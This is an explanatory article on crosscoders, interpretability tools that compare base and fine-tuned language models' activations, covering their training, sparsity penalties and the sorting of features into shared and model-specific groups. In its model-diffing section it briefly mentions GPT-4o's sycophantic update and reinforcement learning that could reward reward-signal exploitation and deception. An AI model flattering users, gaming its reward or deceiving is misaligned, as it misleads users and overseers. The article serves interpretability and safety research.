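# Crosscoders for comparing model activations: how difference features are found, and why they are available at some layers and not others

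## Background: layers, activations and sparse features

A crosscoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of two or more language models, or of several layers of one model, to find what they share and where they differ. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models compute their outputs. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024) as a variant of an older tool, the sparse autoencoder. Both tools work on the vectors of numbers that pass from layer to layer inside a transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

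### The residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A transformer begins by turning each token into a vector, its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention block moves information between the vectors of different tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the general equation, which for layer 13 comes to

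h₁₃ = h₁₂ + a₁₃ + m₁₃

Here h₁₂ is the vector after layer 12, a₁₃ is what attention adds, and m₁₃ is what the MLP adds after working on h₁₂ + a₁₃. (The equation leaves out a rescaling step.) Following the sum back to the embedding h₀ gives

h₁₃ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₁₃ + m₁₃)

This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Information that one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, a final step converts it into probabilities for the next token.

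An activation is the vector that a model computes for one token at one point in the network, called a site. The residual stream after layer 13 is one site, and the output of the MLP inside layer 13 is another. The residual stream after layer 14 is a third, and it differs from the residual stream after layer 13 because layer 14 has added its attention and MLP outputs. Researchers fit the tools described below to particular sites, so it matters which site an activation came from.

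### Why single neurons are hard to read

Interpreting an activation one entry at a time seldom works. The units of an MLP are called neurons, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. There is even less reason to expect single entries of the residual stream to mean anything, because rotating the whole space, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior.

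The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks. One was trained to compress five artificial input properties into two numbers and then recover them. When all five properties were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. Networks of this kind stored more properties than they had dimensions when each property was usually absent. Because the directions overlap, a property that is present also produces faint traces of others, which is called interference. If properties rarely occur together, interference does little harm, and the network's nonlinear step can filter out small traces.

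That demonstration used toy networks, and superposition may not fully explain polysemantic neurons in large ones. Bricken and colleagues describe a case where a neuron becomes polysemantic without superposition. In their example, a single neuron is either on or off, and there are four mutually exclusive properties, each of which predicts a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one property and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the neuron that fires for two. Under either explanation, neurons are the wrong unit, so researchers look for directions in activation space instead.

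### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that finds such directions by rewriting activations from one site of one model as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a feature, also called a latent. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the version described below to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet.

An activation x comes in. The encoder computes how strongly each feature i is active on it, using a learned vector eᵢ and a learned offset bᵢ:

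fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Taking the maximum with zero (a ReLU, in the field's vocabulary) allows a feature to be fully off. The decoder then builds an approximation of x. Each feature has a decoder vector dᵢ, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction, and the decoder sums these vectors in proportion to the feature activations, plus a constant c:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all the learned quantities to make the following loss small, on average over a very large number of tokens:

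loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the true activation and the approximation. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the SAE could reconstruct every activation well by spreading it over a huge number of features, which would make it no easier to understand. The penalty includes the factor ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise shrink every fᵢ and lengthen every dᵢ to match, which would lower the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged.

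Two measures of sparsity are common. L0 is the number of features active on a token, and L1 is the sum of their strengths. Suppose three features are active with strengths 4, 1 and 0.5, and all decoder vectors have length 1. Then L0 is 3 and L1 is 5.5. Halving all three strengths lowers L1 to 2.75 but leaves L0 at 3. An interpreter wants a low L0, but L0 changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient for training, so the loss above uses L1 instead. The L1 penalty also reduces the strength of features that should stay active. Some newer designs, such as TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features on each token.

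Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. For 82% of the features they checked in the smallest SAE, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so most of these features did not simply duplicate individual neurons.

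The dictionaries were far from complete, though. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, but not all of it, and in the largest SAE roughly 65% of the features never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. A concept can therefore be present in a model without having its own feature in the dictionary, which matters when a comparison relies on a feature being absent.

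### Testing what a feature does

Researchers usually guess a feature's meaning from the texts on which it is most active. This shows only a correlation, so they use three other tools to test whether the feature has any effect.

Steering means adding or subtracting a feature's decoder vector while the model runs and watching how the output changes. Templeton and colleagues found a feature active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

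Activation patching overwrites some activations in one run of a model with activations saved from another (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt with one activation taken from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried the information that separates the two prompts.

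Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, here usually two sets of next-token probabilities. For distributions P and Q it is Σ P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t)), summed over all tokens t, and it is zero only when the two are identical. If P gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while Q gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37. Researchers comparing models often use it with patching to measure how much of one model's behaviour a patch restores.

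### The question of model diffing

Developers build most language models in stages. They first train a base model to predict the next token on a very large body of text. They then train it further on a smaller amount of material, for instance to answer as a helpful assistant, which produces a fine-tuned model. Model diffing is the study of what changed inside the model between the base and fine-tuned versions.

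The term "model diffing" comes from software, where a programmer reviews an update by running a "diff" tool, which lists the lines that differ from the previous version, instead of rereading the whole program. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) gives the example of reading fifty changed lines rather than a million lines in all. Lindsey and colleagues trace the idea of diffing neural networks to OpenAI's Clarity team, an interpretability group under Chris Olah, which formulated the problem in 2018. An early public description appeared in 2019 in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, an essay that another researcher wrote after long exchanges with Olah. It describes systematically comparing models at the level of "high-level concepts and abstractions", and suggests that an overseer could use such a comparison to follow how a model develops during training. The term's meaning has since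 narrowed somewhat. *Model Diffing*, an index page on the forum LessWrong, notes that it may refer specifically to the internal changes that fine-tuning makes.

Safety researchers want to compare model versions because evaluations detect only what their designers thought to test for. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that evaluations therefore miss unexpected changes between versions. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model markedly sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree). Anthropic suggests that a diff against the previous version might have revealed the change before release, which is plausible, although nobody has shown it. Many worrying behaviours are also likely to arise during fine-tuning. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues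 (2025) give the example of long reinforcement learning runs, which could reward a model for exploiting its reward signal and acting deceptively.

Fine-tuning also takes far less computation than pretraining, so it should make few changes, and a short list of changes is easier to study than a whole model. Lindsey and colleagues cite some supporting evidence from work in which SAEs trained on a base model mostly carried over to its fine-tuned version. Minder and colleagues are more cautious. They say many studies have proposed that fine-tuning mainly reuses what is already in the model, but conclusive evidence is still missing.

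### Why two separate dictionaries do not line up

A natural way to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version is to train an SAE on each and list the features that appear in only one of them. The first obstacle, a minor one, is that an SAE's features have no inherent order, so feature 4,012 in one SAE is unrelated to feature 4,012 in the other. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) matches features with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs the features of two SAEs so that the average similarity within pairs is as high as possible. The similarity measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

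They trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and the same data, varying only the random seed that set the starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For SAEs with about 32,000 features on the small model Pythia 160M, 42% of features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Because both SAEs in each pair described the same model, none of the unmatched features reflected a difference between models. Using this procedure to compare a base model with a fine-tuned one would therefore produce a list of "differences" that came largely from chance variation in SAE training. Reading the features would not reveal which differences were real, since many of the unmatched features have a clear meaning.

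Later work suggests that the problem remains but is less severe. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature from one run reappeared in another about 75% of the time on average. Their test was looser, as it compared only decoder vectors and let several features share a counterpart. The features that almost never reappeared fired less often and contributed little to the reconstruction. Together, though, these features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, which suggests that the SAEs had found the same material and divided it differently.

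The size of the dictionary also changes how an SAE divides concepts into features. In the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained, a single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. One-to-one matching handles such cases poorly because it pairs the broad feature with at most one of the eleven, which makes the other ten appear new.

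A crosscoder avoids the matching step by training one dictionary on both models. The dictionary has a single set of feature activations and a separate decoder for each model, so feature 4,012, for example, is the same entry in both.

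## How a crosscoder is built and trained

A crosscoder for two models has the same parts as an SAE, except that its encoder and decoder each have two halves, one per model.

### One training step

A crosscoder trains on activations from a base model A and its fine-tuned version B, taken at the same site in each, such as the residual stream after layer 13. Each training step uses a batch of tokens and updates only the crosscoder's weights. Training repeats this step many thousands of times.

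The first step is to run the same text through both models and save the activation at the chosen site for every token. Each token then has a pair of activations, xᴬ from model A and xᴮ from model B.

The encoder converts this pair into one strength per feature. Feature i has an encoder vector for each model, eᵢᴬ and eᵢᴮ, and a single offset bᵢ:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢᴬ · xᴬ + eᵢᴮ · xᴮ + bᵢ)

The crosscoder sums the two encoder outputs before setting negative values to zero, so evidence from either model can make a feature active. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) averages the outputs instead, which makes little difference because doubling the encoder weights turns the average back into the sum.

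Each model's decoder then builds a reconstruction from the same strengths, using its own decoder vectors and its own constant:

x̂ᴬ = cᴬ + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᴬ

x̂ᴮ = cᴮ + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᴮ

Finally, the training algorithm adjusts all the crosscoder's weights slightly to lower the loss. In the original design by Lindsey and colleagues, the loss for two models is

loss = ‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

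They wrote the formulas as sums over any set of layers, and the same formulas apply when the activations come from different models.

Both decoders use the same strength fᵢ, so a feature whose decoder vector has length 1 in A and 0.5 in B adds twice as much to A's reconstruction as to B's on every token where it is active. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) shows the effect of loosening this constraint by making each dictionary entry a block of several numbers instead of one. On artificial data with 64 shared features and 32 exclusive to each side, the crosscoder often put an A-only feature and an unrelated B-only feature in the same block, where one decoder could use some of the numbers and the other could use the rest. An ordinary crosscoder cannot divide an entry this way because it has only one number per feature.

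A comment under an open replication by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, describes a crosscoder more simply, as an SAE trained on the two activations joined end to end. Minder and colleagues confirm that the encoder and decoder formulas are the same for both. But the sparsity penalty is different, and it affects whether the crosscoder finds any model-specific features.

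### Why the penalty adds the two decoder lengths

Lindsey and colleagues measure each feature by the sum of the lengths of its two decoder vectors, ‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖. An SAE trained on joined activations would instead use the length of the joined decoder vector, √(‖dᵢᴬ‖² + ‖dᵢᴮ‖²).

To see the difference, suppose that activations have only two entries, and that on some token, model A's activation is (3, 0) and model B's is (3, 4). The crosscoder has two features, and all its offsets and constants are zero.

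| | Encoder vector for A | Encoder vector for B | Strength | Decoder vector for A | Decoder vector for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Feature 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 + 4 = 4 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

The reconstructions are exact:

x̂ᴬ = 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 0) = (3, 0)

x̂ᴮ = 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) = (3, 4)

Feature 1 is shared, and feature 2 is specific to model B. Leaving out the factor λ, the two penalties are

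sum of lengths: 3 × (1 + 1) + 4 × (0 + 1) = 6 + 4 = 10

joined length: 3 × √(1² + 1²) + 4 × √(0² + 1²) ≈ 4.24 + 4 = 8.24

The penalty on feature 2 is 4 under both the sum and the joined length. The penalty on feature 1 is 6 under the sum but 4.24 under the joined length, about 29% lower, because the feature is spread evenly over both models.

Lindsey and colleagues avoided this discount for two reasons. One is that it makes a crosscoder's loss hard to compare with the loss of separate SAEs. In the example, an SAE for model A would need one feature at strength 3, and an SAE for model B would need two features at strengths 3 and 4. With decoder vectors of length 1, their penalties would be 3 and 7, which add up to 10, the same as the crosscoder's penalty under the sum. Under the joined length, the crosscoder would have a lower loss than the two SAEs combined without reconstructing anything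 more accurately.

The other reason is that the joined length tends to produce only shared features. Suppose a feature matters to model B, where its decoder vector has length 1, but training has also left it with a useless decoder vector of length 0.1 for model A. Removing the leftover vector lowers the penalty per unit of strength from 1.1 to 1 under the sum, but only from about 1.005 to 1 under the joined length, a reduction twenty times smaller. The joined length's reduction becomes relatively smaller still as the leftover vector shrinks, because the sum pushes the vector toward zero equally hard at every length, while the push from the joined length falls to zero. Minder and colleagues make the same point by plotting the gradients of the two penalties. The sum's push can also remove a decoder vector that the reconstruction still needs, which makes a shared feature look model-specific.

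Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tested both penalties on crosscoders for the small model Pythia-1.4B. They compared layer 12 with layer 16, and the model at training step 71,000 with the finished model. They counted a feature as exclusive if one side had more than 90% of its total decoder length. The joined-length penalty produced no exclusive features at any of three penalty strengths. The sum penalty produced some in both comparisons and correctly produced none when both inputs were identical.

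The number of exclusive features depended heavily on λ. In the comparison of layers, about 28% of features were exclusive at the weakest penalty, but more than 2,700 features were active per token, far too many for a readable description. At the strongest penalty, about 1% were exclusive and about 63 were active per token. These figures come from a single random seed, so they support the choice of the sum but are weak evidence of how many exclusive features to expect.

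Lindsey and colleagues report that the joined length gives a better trade-off than the sum between reconstruction error and the number of active features. They suggest it for work where neither model-specific features nor comparisons with separate SAEs matter, but they used the sum in all their experiments.

### BatchTopK: a fixed budget of active features

With an L1 penalty, researchers control sparsity only indirectly, by adjusting λ and checking how many features remain active. Minder and colleagues wanted 100 active features per token for their crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Their first pass over the data gave about 112, so they raised the penalty slightly for the second pass and ended at about 101.

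They also trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, a rule that other researchers had developed for SAEs. BatchTopK sets the number directly and removes the penalty from the loss. For every token and feature in a batch, it computes a score:

vᵢ = fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

If the batch has n tokens and the target is k features per token, the rule keeps the n × k highest scores in the whole batch and sets all other feature strengths to zero. With two tokens and k = 2, for example, it keeps four scores, of which three can come from a complicated token and one from a simple token. The older TopK rule would keep exactly two for each token.

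The score includes the decoder lengths for the same reason as the SAE penalty does: strength alone is a poor measure of how much a feature contributes. In the example above, if only one feature could stay active on that token, a ranking by strength would keep feature 2, which has strength 4, over feature 1, which has strength 3. The reconstructions would then be (0, 0) and (0, 4), with a total squared error of 9 + 9 = 18. The weighted scores are 6 for feature 1 and 4 for feature 2, so BatchTopK keeps feature 1. Both reconstructions are then (3, 0), and the total squared error is 0 + 16 = 16.

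The rule has to change after training because researchers often want to run a crosscoder on a single sentence, and a feature's activity there should not depend on which other texts are in the batch. Minder and colleagues therefore replace the ranking with a fixed threshold θ, computed by taking the lowest score kept in each training batch and averaging these values. At inference, a feature is active only if its score is above θ, so the number of active features varies from token to token but averages about k.

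BatchTopK also reconstructs activations better at the same sparsity. On Llama 3.1 8B, with about 200 active features per token, Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder explained 76.6% of the variance in held-out activations, and their BatchTopK crosscoder explained 81.5%. But they prefer BatchTopK mainly because its loss contains no term that pushes decoder vectors towards zero. They also tried using the joined length in the score, but this did not yield more features that were truly specific to the chat model.

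A crosscoder with a fixed budget does not always find exclusive features. Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder found some, but Delisle and Tan's TopK crosscoders found none. The two studies differed in several ways, including the models compared, dictionary size and amount of training data, so it is unclear why their results disagree.

### A published recipe

Jiralerspong and Bricken published unusually complete training details. Their main comparison was between two chat models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They trained a standard crosscoder and a modified design on the residual stream at the middle layer of each model, using the same settings for both crosscoders.

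The dictionary has 131,072 features, 32 times the 4,096 entries in each model's activation. BatchTopK keeps an average of 200 active per token, or about 0.15% of the dictionary. The researchers formed 100 million activation pairs for training by matching tokens across the two models' different tokenizers. Training runs for 100,000 steps with 2,048 pairs in each, so it uses each pair about twice.

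#### Choosing the text

Half of the training text comes from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of one million conversations between people and chatbots. A crosscoder can learn a feature only if the feature is active somewhere in the training text. Web pages alone would contain few examples of a model refusing a request or answering a question about itself, and these are the behaviours chat training is most likely to change.

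The format of the conversations also matters. Chat models use special tokens to mark the start and end of each turn, and a base model may never have learned to handle them. When Kissane and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, they found that the official chat format often broke the base model. They labelled the turns with the plain words "User" and "Assistant" instead, although they suspected that some chat features are active mainly on the special tokens.

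Minder and colleagues later supported that suspicion. They kept the official format for the same two models, and many of the chat-specific features they found were active mostly on the markers. They suggest that the earlier crosscoder may have found fewer such features partly because it used the plain format and a smaller dictionary. For Llama models, they replaced some of the markers with ordinary tokens, such as line breaks and hash signs, because the base and chat versions represent those markers very differently.

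Minder and colleagues point out another weakness of conversation datasets. The replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M come from other chatbots, so a crosscoder trained on them learns how a model processes those chatbots' answers rather than its own.

#### Normalising the activations

Activation vectors from different models can differ greatly in length, and the reconstruction error is a squared distance. If model B's activations were ten times as long as model A's, and both reconstructions missed by the same percentage, B's error would be 100 times as large. Training would then mostly reduce B's error and do little to reduce A's.

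Jiralerspong and Bricken prevent this by rescaling the activations so that their median length is √((d₁ + d₂)/2), where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of entries in the two models' activations. For Llama and Qwen, this length is 64. The scale of the activations also affects the lengths of the decoder vectors, which researchers later compare to sort the features. In Minder and colleagues' Gemma crosscoders, for example, the chat model's activations were longer than the base model's, so even shared features tended to have somewhat longer decoder vectors on the chat side.

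#### Masking outlier tokens

After rescaling by the median, individual tokens can still have extreme activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken found that some of Qwen's activations were up to ten times as long as the median, especially at the first token of a text. In each training step, they excluded from the loss any activation more than twice as long as the batch median. Kissane and colleagues simply dropped the first token of every sequence.

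Experiments by Delisle and Tan suggest that the simpler method of excluding the first token works for some models and not others. They measured how much of the variation in a model's activations lies along a single direction, the first principal component. At the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the share was 97%, and it fell to 3% once they excluded the first token. At the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, it was still 99.7% after the same exclusion, so the extreme activations also occur elsewhere in the text. A cut-off based on the length of the activation vectors can exclude those as well.

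A few extreme tokens can also make a dictionary look much better than it is. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B accounted for 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction, where most of the information about ordinary text lies.

Crosscoders have the same problem. Delisle and Tan trained small crosscoders on Pythia-1.4B with different random seeds and looked at the 50 features that contributed most to the reconstruction. Only about 3% of these reappeared under another seed. Rescaling the two sides separately did not help. When they removed the dominant direction from each activation before encoding and added it back after decoding, between 83% and 93% of the top features reappeared. The share for the whole dictionary hardly changed, staying between 60% and 73%, so the instability was concentrated in the features that a researcher would probably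 look at first. They did not test masking on crosscoders, so it is unclear how much of this instability masking would remove.

#### Starting weights and the sparsity schedule

Whether a crosscoder trains successfully can depend on its starting weights. Minder and colleagues give each feature the same starting weights for both models, so every feature begins as perfectly shared and becomes model-specific only through training. They found that the starting length of the decoder vectors was crucial, but no single value worked everywhere. They used 1.0 for BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, 0.3 for BatchTopK on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.05 for their L1 crosscoder on Gemma. The table compares three published recipes.

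| | Jiralerspong and Bricken | Minder and colleagues | Kissane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B | Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | Gemma 2 2B, base and chat |
| Features | 131,072 | 73,728 | 16,384 |
| Sparsity rule | BatchTopK | BatchTopK (also L1) | L1 |
| Active features per token | 200 | 100 | 81 |
| Training data | 100 million pairs | 100 million tokens each of web and chat text | 400 million tokens |
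| Starting decoder length | 0.4 | 1.0 (L1: 0.05) | 0.08 |

Jiralerspong and Bricken also relax the sparsity rule early in training. They start with 1,000 active features per token and lower the number steadily to 200 over the first 5,000 steps. This gives more features a chance to become useful before the limit tightens. Minder and colleagues used the same schedule on Llama 3.1 8B and recommend it to prevent dead features.

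#### Reviving dead features

A dead feature is one that has stopped firing. Under BatchTopK, a feature that is never selected gets no training signal from the reconstruction error, so it is likely to stay dead and waste part of the dictionary unless something else revives it. Jiralerspong and Bricken count a feature as dead if it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens, and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which describes a newer variant, uses the same limit. A shorter limit would wrongly count features for rare concepts as dead.

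The remedy is an extra term in the loss, called AuxK. At each step, the method

1. computes the error that the active features leave behind, e = x − x̂;
2. selects the dead features whose encoder vectors respond most strongly to e (typically 512 of them);
3. uses only those features to build an approximation ê of the error; and
4. adds 0.03 × ‖e − ê‖² to the loss.

The dead features are therefore trained on what the rest of the dictionary fails to capture, and some become useful enough to activate again. The extra term adds about 10% to the computation.

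With these settings, 5.6% of the features in Jiralerspong and Bricken's standard crosscoder were dead, and the reconstructions accounted for 81.7% of the variance in the activations. A difference between the two models that lies in the remaining 18.3% may not appear in any feature.

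## How features are sorted into shared and model-specific

Training gives each feature two decoder vectors but does not label it as shared or model-specific. Researchers label it afterwards by comparing the lengths of the two vectors and, for features that both models use, their directions.

### The relative decoder norm

The relative decoder norm is one model's share of a feature's total decoder length. For model B it is

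Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴮ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

In the two-feature example above, feature 1 has a decoder vector of length 1 for each model, so R = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 and the feature is shared. Feature 2 has length 0 for model A and length 1 for model B, so R = 1/(0 + 1) = 1 and the feature is specific to model B. A feature that reconstructed only model A would have R = 0. The lengths can be compared fairly because both decoders multiply their vectors by the same strength.

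A trained feature's relative norm is seldom exactly 0 or 1. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that a decoder length of exactly zero practically never occurs in a standard crosscoder, because the loss rewards each feature for reducing the error in both models. Researchers therefore choose cut-offs. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues count a feature as exclusive to one model if its relative norm is below 0.05 or above 0.95.

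Minder and colleagues use a different formula, which divides by the longer of the two lengths instead of their sum:

Δᵢ = ½ (1 + (‖dᵢᴮ‖ − ‖dᵢᴬ‖) / max(‖dᵢᴬ‖, ‖dᵢᴮ‖))

The two formulas agree only at 0, 0.5 and 1. If A's decoder vector is one fifth as long as B's, R is 0.83 and Δ is 0.9. This feature barely counts as model-specific under Minder and colleagues' cut-offs and falls well short under Mishra-Sharma and colleagues'. The table shows how much the published rules differ.

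| | Formula | Model-specific | Shared | Longest the shorter vector can be, relative to the longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra-Sharma and colleagues | R | below 0.05 or above 0.95 | peak near 0.5 | about 5% |
| Delisle and Tan | R | below 0.1 or above 0.9 | not needed | about 11% |
| Minder and colleagues | Δ | 0 to 0.1 or 0.9 to 1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 20% |

Both formulas remain in use. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) uses Δ to compare an ordinary ("dense") model with a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only part of its network for each token. The direction of the scale also varies. *Delta-Crosscoder* measures the base model's share, so a value near 1 marks a base-specific feature, whereas in Minder and colleagues' work it marks a chat-specific one.

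For their standard crosscoder for Llama and Qwen, Jiralerspong and Bricken take the 500 features with the most extreme relative norms on each side instead of using a fixed cut-off. The mean Llama share among the 500 most Llama-leaning features was 0.888, meaning a Qwen decoder vector about one eighth as long as the Llama one. On the Qwen side the mean was 0.165, meaning a Llama vector about one fifth as long as the Qwen one. Cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.95 would have excluded at least half of each set. Ranking has the drawback of always producing 500 candidates per model, however similar the models are.

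Decoder lengths depend on the scale of the activations, so a difference in scale between the models can shift all of these values. If model B's activations were 1.5 times as long as model A's throughout, a feature equally important to both would have R = 0.6 and Δ = 0.67, which is outside the range that Minder and colleagues call shared. In their published code for *crosscoder model diff replication*, Kissane and colleagues prevent this by rescaling each model's activations separately to the same average length.

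### The first result: Claude 3 Sonnet

Lindsey and colleagues first tried this sorting on Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle-layer residual streams of the fine-tuned model and its base model. The features' relative norms, which range from 0 to 1, formed three obvious clusters: base-specific, shared and specific to the fine-tuned model. The cut-offs between groups therefore did not have to be arbitrary.

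Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 features specific to it, and together these made up about 1% of the dictionary. That fits the expectation that fine-tuning changes only a small part of a model. But the sum penalty pushes short decoder vectors towards zero, so it may have exaggerated the separation between the clusters.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found the same three peaks in smaller models resembling Claude 3 Sonnet and in artificial activations they built from known shared and exclusive components. The artificial activations show that a crosscoder produces three peaks when three real groups exist, but not that every feature in an outer peak is exclusive to one model.

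Lindsey and colleagues hoped that the model-specific features would show what Claude had learned or forgotten during fine-tuning, and a few seemed to. Some of the base-specific features represented conversations between a human and an assistant that conflicted with how Claude is trained to behave. One was active on dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. A base model could have learned this feature from transcripts of older assistants, and fine-tuning might then have replaced it.

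The researchers say they cherry-picked these examples and that most of the model-specific features were not immediately interpretable. They had more success when they picked tokens of interest and inspected the features active there, which often included clearly interpretable ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later found that model-specific features are often active in unrelated contexts, which helps explain why they are hard to interpret.

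### Comparing the directions of the two decoder vectors

The relative norm ignores direction, so researchers run a second test on the shared features. They compute the cosine similarity between each feature's two decoder vectors:

cos = (dᵢᴬ · dᵢᴮ) / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

For feature 1 in the example, both vectors are (1, 0) and the similarity is 1. If B's vector were (0, 1) instead, the relative norm would still be 0.5 but the similarity would be 0. If it were (−1, 0), the similarity would be −1. The test does not work for feature 2 because its vector for model A has length zero and therefore no direction.

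The test also requires each entry in one model's activation to correspond to the same entry in the other's. This is reasonable to assume for a base model and its fine-tuned version, since fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights. Two models trained separately have unrelated coordinates, so a low similarity between them would be uninformative.

In Claude 3 Sonnet, almost all the shared features had closely aligned decoder vectors, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that these features represent the same concept and have the same function in both models. For a few thousand shared features, however, the similarity was very low or even negative. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these existing concepts in a new way, although they did not investigate in depth. A researcher who looked only at relative norms would miss these features, which are a substantial addition to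 the four to five thousand model-specific features on each side.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues offer some support for this reading. In their smaller models, the similarities peaked near 1, with a broad tail reaching below zero. When they rotated the directions of shared components further apart in their artificial data, the similarities fell, as expected. This confirms that the measure detects a changed direction, but not that the change affects what the model does, since later layers could have adapted to use the new direction as they would have used the old one.

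Another possible explanation is that some of these features combine two different concepts. A crosscoder treats two directions as one feature if they are active on the same tokens, so it could pair a concept from the base model with an unrelated concept from the fine-tuned model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues observed that shared features with low similarity are often active on a single token in specific contexts. Such a pairing would be easiest there, because anything the two models represent at that token would be active at the same time. Steering each model with its own decoder vector would help distinguish these explanations.

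### The open replication on Gemma 2 2B

Claude's weights are not public, so outside researchers could not check the result on the same model. Kissane and colleagues repeated the experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and released the crosscoder, which has 16,384 features. They used the residual stream entering layer 14, which is the same as the residual stream leaving layer 13.

The crosscoder accounted for about 78% of the variance in each model's activations. When Kissane and colleagues replaced the activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions while the models ran, the loss on next-token prediction rose by 0.49 for the base model and 0.45 for the chat model. This means the typical probability of the correct token fell by a little over a third. Setting the activations to zero would have raised the loss about twenty times as much. They judged the crosscoder good enough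 for interpretability research, but with substantial room for improvement.

The main findings matched Anthropic's. Most features fell into the same three groups. The vast majority of features with a relative norm between 0.3 and 0.7 had closely aligned decoder vectors, but a few had very low or negative similarities.

Kissane and colleagues counted about 225 chat-specific features in Gemma and only about 60 base-specific ones, whereas the two groups in Claude 3 Sonnet were nearly equal in size. They did not know whether the imbalance came from Gemma or from their training set-up, partly because they did not know what text Anthropic had used.

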